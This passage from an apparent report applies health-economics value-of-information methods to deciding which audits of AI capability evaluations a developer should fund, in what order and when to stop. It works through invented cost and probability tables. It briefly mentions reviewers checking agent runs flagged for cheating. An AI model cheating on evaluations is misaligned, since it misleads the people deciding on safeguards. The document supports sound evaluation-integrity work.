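Averaged over the two possible audit results, the expected loss is 0.17 × 7.147 + 0.83 × 6.205 = 6.365, in millions of dollars. The expected loss without the audit is $9 million, so the audit's expected value of sample information (EVSI) is $2.635 million. If the audit costs $300,000, its expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is about $2.3 million.

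With a sensitivity of 50%, the EVSI falls to 1.12, and with a sensitivity below about 28%, it is 0. At 20%, for example, a clean report would still leave a 9.5% chance that the model was above the threshold. That is more than the break-even probability of 9.1%, so the developer would keep heightened safeguards whatever the auditors reported.

For any audit that is more likely to flag strict grading than sound grading, these results follow from a short formula:

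EVSI = 4.05 × specificity − 5.05 × (1 − sensitivity), or 0 if that is negative.

The first term is the saving when the audit correctly finds that the grading is sound. The second is the harm from missing the flaw and mistakenly switching to standard safeguards. One more percentage point of sensitivity is therefore worth about $50,000, and one more point of specificity is worth about $40,000.

For contamination, the dangerous error is instead a false alarm, because the developer would switch to standard safeguards if the auditors found contamination. The formula becomes 4.45 × sensitivity − 5.45 × (1 − specificity), which gives about 3.02 for an audit with the same accuracy. A developer who knows only that an audit is "90% accurate" cannot tell which kind of error it makes or how serious that error would be.

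The same arithmetic can compare different designs for one audit. In this invented comparison, values and costs are in millions of dollars:

| Design | Sensitivity | Specificity | EVSI | Cost | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | 55% | 85% | 1.17 | 0.01 | 1.16 |
| Automated scan, then experts check what it flags | 50% | 98% | 1.44 | 0.10 | 1.34 |
| Experts review a sample of tasks | 80% | 90% | 2.64 | 0.30 | 2.34 |
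| Experts review every task | 95% | 97% | 3.68 | 1.50 | 2.18 |

The developer should choose the sample, although the scan is much cheaper and the full review is worth more before costs. Having experts check the scan's flags removes most false alarms, but it cannot find the flaws that the scan missed.

### How many tasks to review

The same choice can include the sample size. Suppose the only remaining doubt about the score of 42 is strict grading, and the developer is unsure what share of the tasks is impossible to pass. Dividing 42 by the share of tasks that can be passed gives a true score above 50 when more than 16% are impossible.

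A beta distribution is a convenient prior for an unknown share. Its two parameters act like counts of broken and sound tasks already seen. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 10% and gives a 20.8% chance that more than 16% of the tasks are broken. With this prior, the developer would choose heightened safeguards, with an expected loss of 7.92, and no review could be worth more than 7.92.

Updating a beta prior means adding the number of broken tasks to its first parameter and the number of sound tasks to its second. If reviewers check 20 random tasks and find one broken, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 28), and the chance that more than 16% of tasks are broken falls to 4.2%. The developer should then switch to standard safeguards. If reviewers found two broken tasks, the chance would be 13.5%, and heightened safeguards would still be better.

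Suppose a review costs $100,000 to set up plus $2,000 per task for reviewers, and they finish ten tasks a day. The table gives the ENBS both when the review delays the release, at a cost of $180,000 per day of delay, and when it causes no delay.

| Tasks reviewed | Most broken tasks that would justify standard safeguards | EVSI | ENBS with delay | ENBS without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None would | 0 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
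| 10 | 0 | 2.84 | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.09 | 3.59 | 3.95 |
| 50 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.38 | 5.28 |
| 100 | 11 | 6.22 | 4.12 | 5.92 |
| 200 | 25 | 6.75 | 2.65 | 6.25 |

A review of four tasks is worthless, because even if all four were sound, there would still be a 10.4% chance of being above the threshold. The next few tasks add a lot of value, and further tasks add less. Of these sizes, 50 tasks is best if the review delays the release, and 200 is best if it does not. The reviewers' fees have little effect on the choice, as is typical when a wrong release would cost far more than an expert's time.

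*A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (2023) derives the best sample size for a different problem, in which losses grow with the square of the error and sampling costs a fixed sum plus a price per item. The best size depends on how strong the prior is, how large the losses are relative to the price per item, and how variable the data are likely to be. If even a sample of that size is worth less than its total cost, it is better not to sample.

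Larger problems need simulation. The analyst draws a set of flaws from the register, simulates the report that an audit would return, and repeats this many times. For each report, the analyst then averages each option's losses over the draws that produced it, and the option with the lowest average is the best choice after that report. If the report is a number, such as a count of broken tasks, the analyst can instead fit a smooth curve of each option's loss against that number, as in the regression method for EVPPI. Rothery and colleagues recommend fitting the curve to the number that the real study would report.

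### Which tasks to review

A random sample is best for estimating the share of broken tasks, but a targeted sample finds more of them. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when choosing which benchmark tasks to run. Strategies that revealed an agent's failures early could be worse for estimating its score on the whole benchmark.

Financial auditors can sample some transactions more heavily than others and still estimate the total error. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023), the chance of drawing a transaction is proportional to its size, or to its size multiplied by its predicted error if the predictions are accurate. A benchmark auditor could likewise draw suspicious tasks more often, then adjust for this when estimating the total error.

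Suppose an automated filter flags 100 of 500 tasks. Experts review 50 flagged tasks and find 35 broken, then review 50 unflagged tasks and find 2 broken. Scaling up each rate gives an estimated 70 broken tasks among the 100 flagged and 16 among the 400 unflagged, or 17.2% of the benchmark. Pooling the two samples would give 37%, which is too high because flagged tasks are overrepresented among those reviewed. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unflagged tasks, since finding 2 broken in 50 is consistent with anything from about 2 to 55 broken in 400. Most further reviews should therefore be of unflagged tasks.

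A developer might only need to know whether a filter has missed many flawed tasks. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows that sampling only the items a filter did not flag is more efficient than sampling the whole set. If reviewers find no misses in a random sample of *n* unflagged items, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate in that group is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 tasks with no misses, and ruling out 1% takes about 300. OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro did not flag 445 tasks, so checking a random 29 of them would have given a useful limit on how many flawed tasks it missed.

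### Automated audits and biased audits

Published tests of automated auditors provide some measurements of sensitivity. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* compared BenchGuard's findings with 24 problems that experts had independently corrected in a biology benchmark. The best single model exactly matched 54.2% of them, and five models together matched 83.3%.

Given their separate match rates, the five models would together have matched about 95% of the problems if their misses had been independent. But they tended to miss the same problems, so a sixth similar model would probably add little. Pooling the models also produced 383 findings, compared with 66 from the best model alone. A developer who acts on any finding from any model gains sensitivity but loses specificity.

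Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran a similar tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The tool found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed independently. People checked a sample of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks and fully confirmed 73% of them.

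These figures imply a specificity of roughly 90%. Of every 1,000 tasks, the tool would flag 257, of which about 188 would be flawed and 69 would be false alarms. If the 188 are two-thirds of all the flawed tasks, there are about 281 flawed tasks and 719 sound ones. The false-alarm rate is then 69/719, or about 10%, and the other 90% of sound tasks are correctly left unflagged. The estimate combines results from different benchmarks, so it could be fairly inaccurate for any one of them.

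These rates describe single tasks, but the strict-grading formula is about the whole evaluation, so the developer should not put them straight into it. In the running example, strict grading makes about 22% of the tasks impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, the tool would flag about 110 tasks if the flaw were present and about 50 if it were not. That gap is far too large to be chance, so a tool that misses a third of broken tasks could still detect the flaw in the evaluation almost every time.

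This works only if the developer knows the tool's error rates on that benchmark. If the false-alarm rate were really 22%, a sound benchmark would produce the same result as a badly flawed one, and scanning more tasks would not help. The share of tasks that Wang and colleagues' tool flagged ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, and false alarms could account for some of that gap. Experts can estimate the false-alarm rate by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged tasks.

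Rothery and colleagues recommend building any expected bias into the simulated data. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the strict-grading auditors share a blind spot with the people who wrote the tests, and would find no flaw in the grading even if there were one. The audit's sensitivity is then 0.8 × 80%, or 64%. Its specificity rises to 92%, because auditors with the blind spot never raise a false alarm. The EVSI falls from 2.635 to 1.908, so it would be worth paying up to about $700,000 more for auditors without that risk.

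Better evidence can also improve an automated audit. Wang and colleagues' tool can read the task and its tests alone, or read them along with records of models attempting the task. With the records, it found major problems in 8.5% more tasks on average across eight benchmarks. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings it made with the records on SWE-bench Verified. A developer that saves these records therefore makes later audits more accurate and often avoids running the models again.

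### What an audit costs

The full cost of an audit includes staff and expert time, computing, access to the model, delay to the release, and other checks the same people could have done instead. For the strict-grading audit, the $300,000 might be $100,000 for reviewers, $20,000 for computing and $180,000 for one day's delay. At that rate, a two-week delay would cancel out the audit's entire value.

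Most published cost figures are for running evaluations, which an audit has to do if it tests a new scaffold or set-up. The table draws on *Evaluating More with Less*, *EarlyEval* (2026), *Video2World* (2026), Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

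| Work | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five models audit 50 biology tasks | $14 | *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* |
| One agent attempts SWE-bench Verified | About $225 | *Evaluating More with Less* |
| The costliest of three models attempts SWE-bench Multimodal | Over $2,200 | *EarlyEval* |
| One agent tries to replicate 20 research papers (PaperBench) | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine methods attempt 222 tasks on modelling interactive worlds from video | About $9,700 and 1,044 hours of agents' time | *Video2World* |
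| Nine models attempt nine agent benchmarks | About $40,000, or $320,000 with eight runs of each | Hugging Face |
| METR times people on its main set of tasks | Tens of thousands of dollars, possibly low hundreds of thousands | AXRP |
| An evaluator buys one unpublished software vulnerability for a harder cybersecurity test | $50,000 to $100,000 | Axios |

The cost of a particular audit can be far from the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, or about $190 each, but Hugging Face reports that one run on GAIA could cost from $7.80 to $2,829. In *Evaluating More with Less*, the cost of running 20% of SWE-bench Verified also varied, from $41 to $80, depending on how the researchers selected the tasks.

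The type of flaw largely determines what the auditors have to pay for. They can check for strict grading by regrading answers the developer already has, but to check for weak elicitation they have to run the model again with better tools, perhaps several times. The two flaws have the same EVPPI in the running example, so if the audits were equally accurate, the one for strict grading would probably have the higher ENBS. Some checks for lenient grading are almost free. Hugging Face cites one in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline customer-service tasks.

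Calendar time can be scarcer than money. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing and several people review the runs flagged for cheating. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks with a new model, through a single rate-limited connection shared with others. They may be unable to do an audit that needs thousands of fresh runs, whatever their budget.

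Experts' time can be worth much more than their salaries. If only three people understand a biology evaluation, assigning them to one audit means losing the value of the next-best work they could have done.

AI agents have made it much cheaper to read tasks and grading scripts. BenchGuard's five models finished their $14 audit in under 12 minutes. A person then took less than an hour to sort through the 272 findings that did not match the experts' corrections. By comparison, OpenAI's engineers carried out 1,430 reviews in the SWE-Bench Pro audit.

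The cost of running models has not fallen in the same way. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, while the price for some models had risen into the thousands of dollars. Researchers can cut tests of simple questions to a hundredth of their size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but Hugging Face reports that they can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 at best. As reading becomes almost free, reruns, expert confirmation and delay make up more of an audit's cost. Audits of weak elicitation have therefore become more expensive relative to audits of grading.

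### Counting every decision the audit informs

A finding about an evaluation can improve more than one release decision. Health economists have a formula for adding up such repeated benefits. Rothery and colleagues multiply the value per person by

*I*₀ + *I*₁/(1 + δ) + *I*₂/(1 + δ)² + … + *I*ₜ/(1 + δ)ᵗ.

Each *I* is the number of people whose treatment the finding would inform in a given period, and *t* is the last period in which the finding is still useful. The discount rate, δ, gives less weight to later benefits. For an evaluation, each *I* is the number of release decisions the finding would inform.

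Suppose the developer releases one model a quarter, expects to use the evaluation for four releases and discounts by 2% a quarter. The discount factors add up to 1 + 0.98 + 0.96 + 0.94, or 3.88. If the strict-grading audit were worth 2.635 for each release, its total value would be 10.2 and its ENBS 9.9.

That figure is probably much too high, because later models may score very differently. Suppose the next model scores 55 on an evaluation with the same four suspected flaws. The chance that its true score is above 50 would be 59.5%, and even if the grading were sound it would be 55%. The developer would use heightened safeguards either way, so the audit would be worth nothing for that release. It could still help with a smaller, cheaper model that scored close to 42.

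Scores can pass a threshold quickly. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month. At that rate, a developer's best model would go from 42 to 50 in just over a month.

The developer can allow for this by weighting each future release by the chance that the audit will still matter to it. If those chances are 100%, 60%, 30% and 10%, the sum falls from 3.88 to 1.97 and the total value falls to 5.2. Discounting makes little difference, since the sum would be 2.0 without it. The analyst should therefore put far more effort into estimating the evaluation's useful life than into choosing a discount rate when the period is this short.

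Reuse can also change which design is best. With one decision, reviewing a sample of tasks had a higher ENBS than reviewing all of them, 2.34 against 2.18. With the equivalent of 1.97 decisions, the full review has the higher ENBS, 5.7 against 4.9. An evaluation that a developer will rely on for several releases is therefore worth auditing more thoroughly than one it will use once.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how long benchmarks last. It studied 60 benchmarks and counted one as saturated when its results could no longer reliably separate the top five models. By this measure, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, so age alone is a weak basis for predicting how long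 a benchmark will stay useful. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks did so.

A developer needs to know whether a test can show that a model has crossed a particular threshold, and a saturated test that cannot rank the best models may still do this for a weaker one. METR introduced its current set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A developer with a threshold of 8 hours could still use them, but even a careful audit of the grading would not make them usable for a threshold of 40 hours.

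An audit also helps only with decisions the developer makes after getting the results. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* shows that allowing for this lowers the EVSI of clinical trials and favours smaller trials. In the example with four releases, an audit that finished after the first release would be worth 2.6 instead of 5.2.

If several evaluations share the same grading software, one audit of that software could inform decisions that depend on any of them, and it would stay useful after the developer replaced the tasks. Published findings about a public benchmark can also help other developers. A company deciding only for itself might leave out the benefit to others, but a regulator or public funder should count it.

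## Choosing a set of audits, their order and when to stop

The value of a set of audits is not the sum of their separate values, so the developer has to compare whole sets, and can often save money by waiting for one result before paying for the next audit.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every audit in the running example is perfectly accurate, so that its value is its EVPPI. The invented costs, in millions of dollars, are:

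| Audit | Value alone | Cost | Net gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 4.45 | 0.6 | 3.85 |
| Strict grading | 4.05 | 0.3 | 3.75 |
| Weak elicitation | 4.05 | 1.5 | 2.55 |
| Crashed runs | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

### Why choosing one audit at a time can fail

A natural rule is to commission the audit with the highest net gain, update the probabilities based on the result, and repeat until no remaining audit is worth its cost. Computer scientists call this kind of rule greedy or myopic. A developer following it would audit for contamination first.

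Half the time, the audit finds no contamination. The chance that the model is above the threshold of 50 then rises to 19%, and heightened safeguards have an expected loss of 8.1. The developer next considers auditing for strict grading. If the grading is too strict, the model is certainly above the threshold and needs heightened safeguards. If the grading is sound, there is still a 10% chance that elicitation was weak and the model is above the threshold. That is just over the break-even probability of 9.1%, so the developer would keep heightened safeguards. Neither finding would change the decision, so the audit is worth 0. By the same reasoning, an audit for weak elicitation is also worth 0.

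The developer therefore stops and pays for heightened safeguards. But there is an 81% chance that both flaws are absent, and a developer who learned that they were could save 10 by switching away from those safeguards. Auditing both flaws therefore has an expected value of 8.1 and costs at most 1.8.

If the first audit finds contamination, the developer switches to standard safeguards. Each remaining audit is then worth only 0.1, so the developer stops in this case too. The overall net gain is 3.85.

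Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, describe the same problem in programs that help doctors choose tests. They point out that the greedy rule is inconsistent, because it values each test as if the doctor would act immediately afterwards but then allows the doctor to order more. The error does not always matter. In an early study they cite, of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, the greedy rule did not significantly reduce accuracy.

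### The best plan for the running example

In the best plan, the developer first audits both strict grading and contamination, at a combined cost of 0.9, and then audits weak elicitation only if those results don't settle the decision.

| Contamination | Strict grading | Probability | Next step | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | 5% | Stop, since the true score is at least 54 | Heightened |
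| Present | Absent | 45% | Stop, since the true score is at most 45 | Standard |
| Absent | Absent | 45% | Audit weak elicitation | Heightened if it is present, otherwise standard |
| Present | Present | 5% | Audit weak elicitation | Heightened if it is present, otherwise standard |

The developer needs the third audit half the time, so the expected cost is 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.65. The plan always leads to the right safeguards, so it removes the whole expected loss of 9, for a net gain of 7.35. Running all three audits at once would also lead to the right safeguards, but it would cost 2.4 and net 6.6.

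The audit for weak elicitation has the lowest net gain of the three when the developer considers each audit alone, but within the plan it is worth 9 whenever the developer runs it. Similarly, Griffin, Welton and Claxton (2010) argue in *Exploring the Research Decision Space* that a quantity hardly worth studying in a one-off medical research project can be well worth studying as part of a sequence, because researchers can abandon the second study if the first makes it unnecessary.

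### Substitutes and complements

*Informational Substitutes* illustrates substitutes and complements with a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes because they provide much of the same information. Temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when they are close together, and the commuter needs both figures to know whether they are.

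Audits tend to be substitutes when any one of them could justify the same change of decision, or when they investigate the same flaw by different methods. They tend to be complements when the developer would need several results before changing course. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a small example of complements. Someone can guess which of two equally likely labels is correct. A right guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 3, and declining to guess earns 0. Two independent tests are available, each right three-quarters of the time.

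After one test, guessing has an expected payoff of ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0, so the test is worthless. With two tests, the person can choose to guess only when the tests agree. Both are right 9/16 of the time and both are wrong 1/16 of the time, so the expected payoff is 9/16 − 3/16, or 6/16.

Whether two audits are substitutes or complements can also change as results arrive. Before any results are in, the audits for strict grading and weak elicitation are worth 4.05 each and 8.1 together, so they are neither. Once the developer has ruled out contamination, they are worth 0 each but still 8.1 together, which makes them complements. A developer who classified pairs of audits only at the start would miss this change.

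### Searching for the best set or sequence

With only a few flaws, the developer can calculate the net gain of every possible set of audits. Crashed runs cannot change the decision in any state, so three flaws and seven sets remain.

| Audits run at once | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grading | 4.05 | 0.3 | 3.75 |
| Contamination | 4.45 | 0.6 | 3.85 |
| Weak elicitation | 4.05 | 1.5 | 2.55 |
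| Strict grading and contamination | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Strict grading and weak elicitation | 8.1 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Contamination and weak elicitation | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| All three | 9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

To find the best sequence, the developer works backwards. Each flaw is either confirmed, ruled out or not yet audited, so three flaws give 27 possible states of knowledge. The developer starts with the states in which every flaw is settled and finds the expected loss of the best release option in each. For each state with one flaw left, the developer compares releasing now with paying for the last audit, then does the same for states with more flaws left, back to the start. Ten flaws give 59,049 states, which a computer can easily handle, but 20 give about 3.5 billion. Krause and Guestrin prove that the general problem belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution, so the developer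 needs a shortcut for long registers.

Looking two audits ahead is often enough. The developer calculates the value of every plan with at most two audits, including plans in which the second depends on the first result. A register of 20 flaws has only 190 pairs. The developer then carries out the first audit of the best plan and repeats the calculation. In the running example, the best two-audit plan is to audit strict grading and then, if the grading is sound, weak elicitation. After the first audit, however, the new calculation favours auditing contamination next, whatever the result. Continuing in this way reproduces the best overall plan.

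Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut. If any single test has a positive net gain, the doctor runs the one with the highest net gain. If not, the program ranks the remaining tests by net gain and values the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups has a positive net gain, the doctor runs the first test in the ranking and the program starts again.

| Rule | First audit | Overall net gain |
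|---|---|---|
| Highest net gain, one at a time | Contamination | 3.85 |
| Highest value per dollar, one at a time | Strict grading | 6.85 |
| Heckerman and colleagues' shortcut | Contamination | 7.08 |
| Two steps ahead | Strict grading | 7.35 |

The shortcut keeps the developer from stopping too early when the first audit rules out contamination, because it values the other two flaws as a group. It falls slightly short of the best plan because it always counts the cost of auditing the whole group. If there is contamination, the other two audits are worth 1 together and cost 1.8, so the developer would stop. But the developer could audit strict grading first and go on to weak elicitation only in the 10% of cases where strict grading is present, which would cost 0.45 on average.

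The second rule in the table does well partly by luck. Strict grading comes first because auditing it takes few resources. If that audit finds no problem, weak elicitation is then worth auditing by itself. If it finds strict grading, the developer gets stuck as before, but this happens only 10% of the time.

### When greedy selection is nearly optimal

Greedy selection has a performance guarantee if audits have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that adding an audit to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) explains that, under this condition, greedily choosing a given number of observations achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. A modified greedy rule has a similar guarantee when observations have different costs and must fit a budget.

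The running example violates the condition. Greedy selection of two audits by value achieves only 56% of the best pair's value (4.5 out of 8.1). *Informational Substitutes* proves that with complements, no efficient general method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value. Even with diminishing returns, the guarantee applies to value before costs are subtracted. If the best set is worth 9 and costs 6, a set worth 63% as much (5.7) at the same cost would lose money.

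*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends the guarantee to choices made step by step, for objectives with a similar kind of diminishing returns. The value of information lacks this property, but *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) replaces it with a measure that has the property. To compute one such measure, the developer multiplies the probabilities of each pair of possible states that call for different decisions, then adds up the products. The developer then picks the audit expected to reduce this total the most per dollar.

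In the running example, the total is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Auditing strict grading removes 0.055 on average, or 0.18 per million dollars, compared with 0.12 per million for contamination and 0.04 for weak elicitation. Strict grading therefore comes first, and repeating the calculation after each result again leads to the best plan. The measure ignores the size of the losses, so it can help choose the next audit but not decide whether to stop. The developer should also remove irrelevant flaws from the register before using this method. If crashed runs were still there, the method would start with them, because learning about them rules out many states even though it has no bearing on the decision.

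### Ordering audits that could settle the question

Computer scientists have studied a problem very close to the developer's. *The Stochastic Score Classification Problem* (Gkenosis, Grammel and colleagues, 2018) describes a doctor who assigns a patient to a risk class by counting positive test results. The doctor can stop once the remaining tests cannot change the class, and wants the order of tests with the lowest expected cost. *Non-Adaptive Stochastic Score Classification and Explainable Halfspace Evaluation* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) allows the results to have different weights, as flaws do when they move a score by different amounts.

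The best order is simple to find in two cases. If a single positive result would settle the question, the auditor should rank audits by cost divided by the chance of a positive result and run the lowest first. If a single negative result would settle it, the auditor should divide by the chance of a negative result instead. In the running example, without contamination, finding either of the other two flaws would show that the model is above the threshold. The ratios are 0.3/0.1 = 3 for strict grading and 1.5/0.1 = 15 for weak elicitation, so the strict grading audit should come first. With contamination, ruling out either flaw would show that the model is below the threshold. The ratios are then 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and 1.5/0.9 = 1.67, which give the same order. *Simple Algorithms for Stochastic Score Classification with Small Approximation Ratios* (2022) combines the two orderings for cases where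 the auditor doesn't know which kind of result will settle the question.

A fixed order can work nearly as well as one that changes with the results. Ghuge and colleagues prove that the best fixed list costs at most a constant multiple of the best flexible plan, however many tests there are. In their experiments, their lists usually cost at most 50% more than a theoretical minimum. The best plan in the running example is a fixed list of strict grading, contamination and weak elicitation that allows stopping early. A list like this is easy to agree on in advance. These methods assume that testing continues until the class is certain, but a developer should sometimes accept some doubt because removing it would cost too much.

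Ghuge and colleagues also consider tests with a set-up cost for each batch. A developer might pay this each time it hires outside auditors or arranges access to the model. The best plan uses 1.5 batches on average, while running all three audits at once uses one. The plan saves 0.75 on the audits themselves, so running all three at once is better if the set-up cost is above 1.5 per batch.

### Budgets and deadlines

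The best plan costs 1.65 on average but can cost as much as 2.4, so a developer with a strict spending limit may have to use a different plan.

| Most the developer can spend | Best plan | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Strict grading | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | Contamination | 3.85 |
| 1.8 | Strict grading, then weak elicitation if the grading is sound | 6.45 |
| 2.4 | The full plan | 7.35 |

Contamination is the best flaw to audit with a budget of 0.6, but it is not in the best set at 1.8 and returns at 2.4. Working down a fixed ranking until the money runs out would therefore give poor results. For example, a developer with a budget of 1.8 who paid to audit contamination first could not afford to audit weak elicitation afterwards. A developer with many evaluations to audit could pool the budgets, so that money left over from one evaluation pays for the third audit of another. The average cost would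 then matter more than the maximum.

The choice also depends on whether the developer can use leftover money elsewhere. With a budget of 0.9, adding the strict grading audit to the contamination audit costs 0.3 and raises the value by only 0.05. This is a poor use of money that could fund other work, but it is worthwhile if the developer would otherwise lose the money.

A deadline can be a reason to run audits in parallel. Suppose that strict grading and contamination each take four days to audit and weak elicitation takes ten. The best plan could take 14 days. If the release decision is due in ten days, the developer could start all three audits at once, for a net gain of 6.6. Half the time, the first two results would settle the question, and the developer could cancel the third audit on day four. If cancelling saved 60% of that audit's cost, the net gain would rise to 7.05.

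### Choosing several studies in health research

*Dimensions of Design Space* (Conti and Claxton, 2008) works through a realistic version of this problem from health economics, choosing which research to fund on zanamivir, a flu drug. The options include a clinical trial, a study of how the disease develops, and a survey of patients' quality of life. The table gives the ENBS at three values for a unit of health. The analysis leaves out each study's fixed costs. Including them would favour funding fewer studies.

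| | £40,000 | £50,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial alone | £69,600 | £1,577,800 | £1,207,700 |
| Disease study alone | 0 | £731,100 | £199,900 |
| Quality-of-life survey alone | £121,000 | £1,335,200 | £838,000 |
| Sum of the three | £190,600 | £3,644,100 | £2,245,600 |
| Combination, each designed separately | £433,800 | £2,129,700 | £1,692,100 |
| Combination, designed together | £524,200 | £2,180,400 | £1,756,700 |

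When a unit of health is valued at £40,000, the combination is worth more than twice the sum of its parts, so the studies are complements, but at the two higher values it is worth less than the sum, so they are substitutes. The value of a unit of health affects the losses from a wrong decision, as a developer's loss table does, so two developers with the same register but different loss tables could need different sets of audits.

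Designing the studies together also changes which ones are worth funding. At £40,000, the best sample size for the disease study is zero if it is designed alone, but 387 patients in the joint design. At £50,000, joint design reduces the total sample from 2,763 patients to 2,614 and still increases the net benefit. The gain from joint design is 21% at £40,000 but only 2% at £50,000, so the extra calculation is most useful when the studies are complements.

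Conti and Claxton assume that all the studies run at the same time. They suggest that doing the survey before designing the trial might be better, but leave the best order for later work. Twelve years later, Rothery and colleagues wrote that the order of different studies had still received little attention.

### When to stop

The developer should stop auditing when no set or sequence of further audits within its remaining budget and time has a positive expected net benefit. It should then choose the release option with the lower expected loss. Fenwick and colleagues give the equivalent rule for health research, that existing evidence is sufficient when no study design has a positive expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS).

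Stopping as soon as the score looks acceptable can lead to much larger losses. Suppose the developer audits strict grading first and finds the grading sound, which happens 90% of the time. The chance that the model is above the threshold falls to 5%, and standard safeguards become the better option. A developer who wanted to release with standard safeguards might stop there, at an expected loss of 5. Auditing contamination, and then weak elicitation if there is no contamination, would remove that loss at an average cost of 1.35, so stopping early is worse by 3.65 on average.

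A developer should also sometimes stop auditing while the model still looks dangerous. Suppose the developer has ruled out strict grading and contamination, and an audit of weak elicitation would cost 12 instead of 1.5. There is a 10% chance that the model is above the threshold, and heightened safeguards have an expected loss of 9. The audit could save at most 9, which is less than it costs, so the developer should stop and keep heightened safeguards, even though the model probably does not need them.

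Researchers can apply the same rule within a single study. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* re-analyses three completed trials as if each had stopped once another pair of patients was not worth the cost. This design had the highest expected net benefit in all three cases, up to 6.7% more than the original trial. In two of them, however, flexible stopping added less than 1% to a fixed design whose sample size was already based on value. Similarly, in the running example, valuing the audits as a group instead of one at a time raises the net gain from 3.85 to 6.6, while waiting for the first two results before deciding on the third adds only another 0.75.

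An audit may also reveal a flaw that nobody had listed. The developer should then add it to the register and apply the stopping rule again, because an audit that was not worth doing before may now be worth doing together with an audit of the new flaw.

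## Auditing before release, during restricted release or afterwards

So far, we have assumed that the developer finishes its audits before releasing the model. It could instead release the model first, widely or to a few users, and carry out the audits while people are using it. Health systems face a similar choice when a promising treatment needs another trial.

### Approval with research and only in research

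*Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) sets out how NICE could make this choice. Besides approving or rejecting a treatment, NICE has two intermediate options. "Approval with research" makes the treatment available to every eligible patient while a study runs, and "only in research" limits it to patients who take part in the study.

Claxton and colleagues argue that even when a treatment looks worth its cost on present evidence, it can be better for a payer to approve it only for use in research. Full approval may commit money that the health service cannot recover if it later reverses the decision. It may also prevent the research, because the manufacturer then has little incentive to test the treatment further and doctors are unlikely to consider it ethical to run a trial in which some patients go without it.

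The second consideration occasionally favours approval. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016) point out in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies* that some evidence, such as that on rare side effects, may come only from widespread use. A payer could approve a treatment that it expects to be poor value for money if the evidence would be worth more than the losses in the meantime.

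The framework has seven questions. *Unifying Research and Reimbursement Decisions* (McKenna, Soares and colleagues) applies them to two treatments, including clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent blood clots. In 2004 NICE recommended up to 12 months of clopidogrel, alongside aspirin, for patients with certain acute heart conditions. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs what NICE could have concluded at the time. The last column of the table is a proposed translation to AI.

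| Question | Clopidogrel | Equivalent for a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Is the treatment expected to be worth its cost? | Yes, and 12 months of treatment looked best | Which release option has the lowest expected loss? |
| Are there significant irrecoverable costs? | No | Could the developer reverse the release? |
| Does more research seem worthwhile? | Yes, since removing all doubt would be worth about £104 million | Is the EVPI higher than the cost of an audit? |
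| Is the research possible with approval? | Probably not, because it needs a randomised trial | Could the audit still go ahead after release? |
| Will other uncertainties resolve over time? | Yes, the patent would expire in seven years | Will a new model soon replace this one? |
| Are the benefits of research greater than its costs? | Probably, even if the trial took seven years | Is the ENBS positive once the audit's duration is included? |
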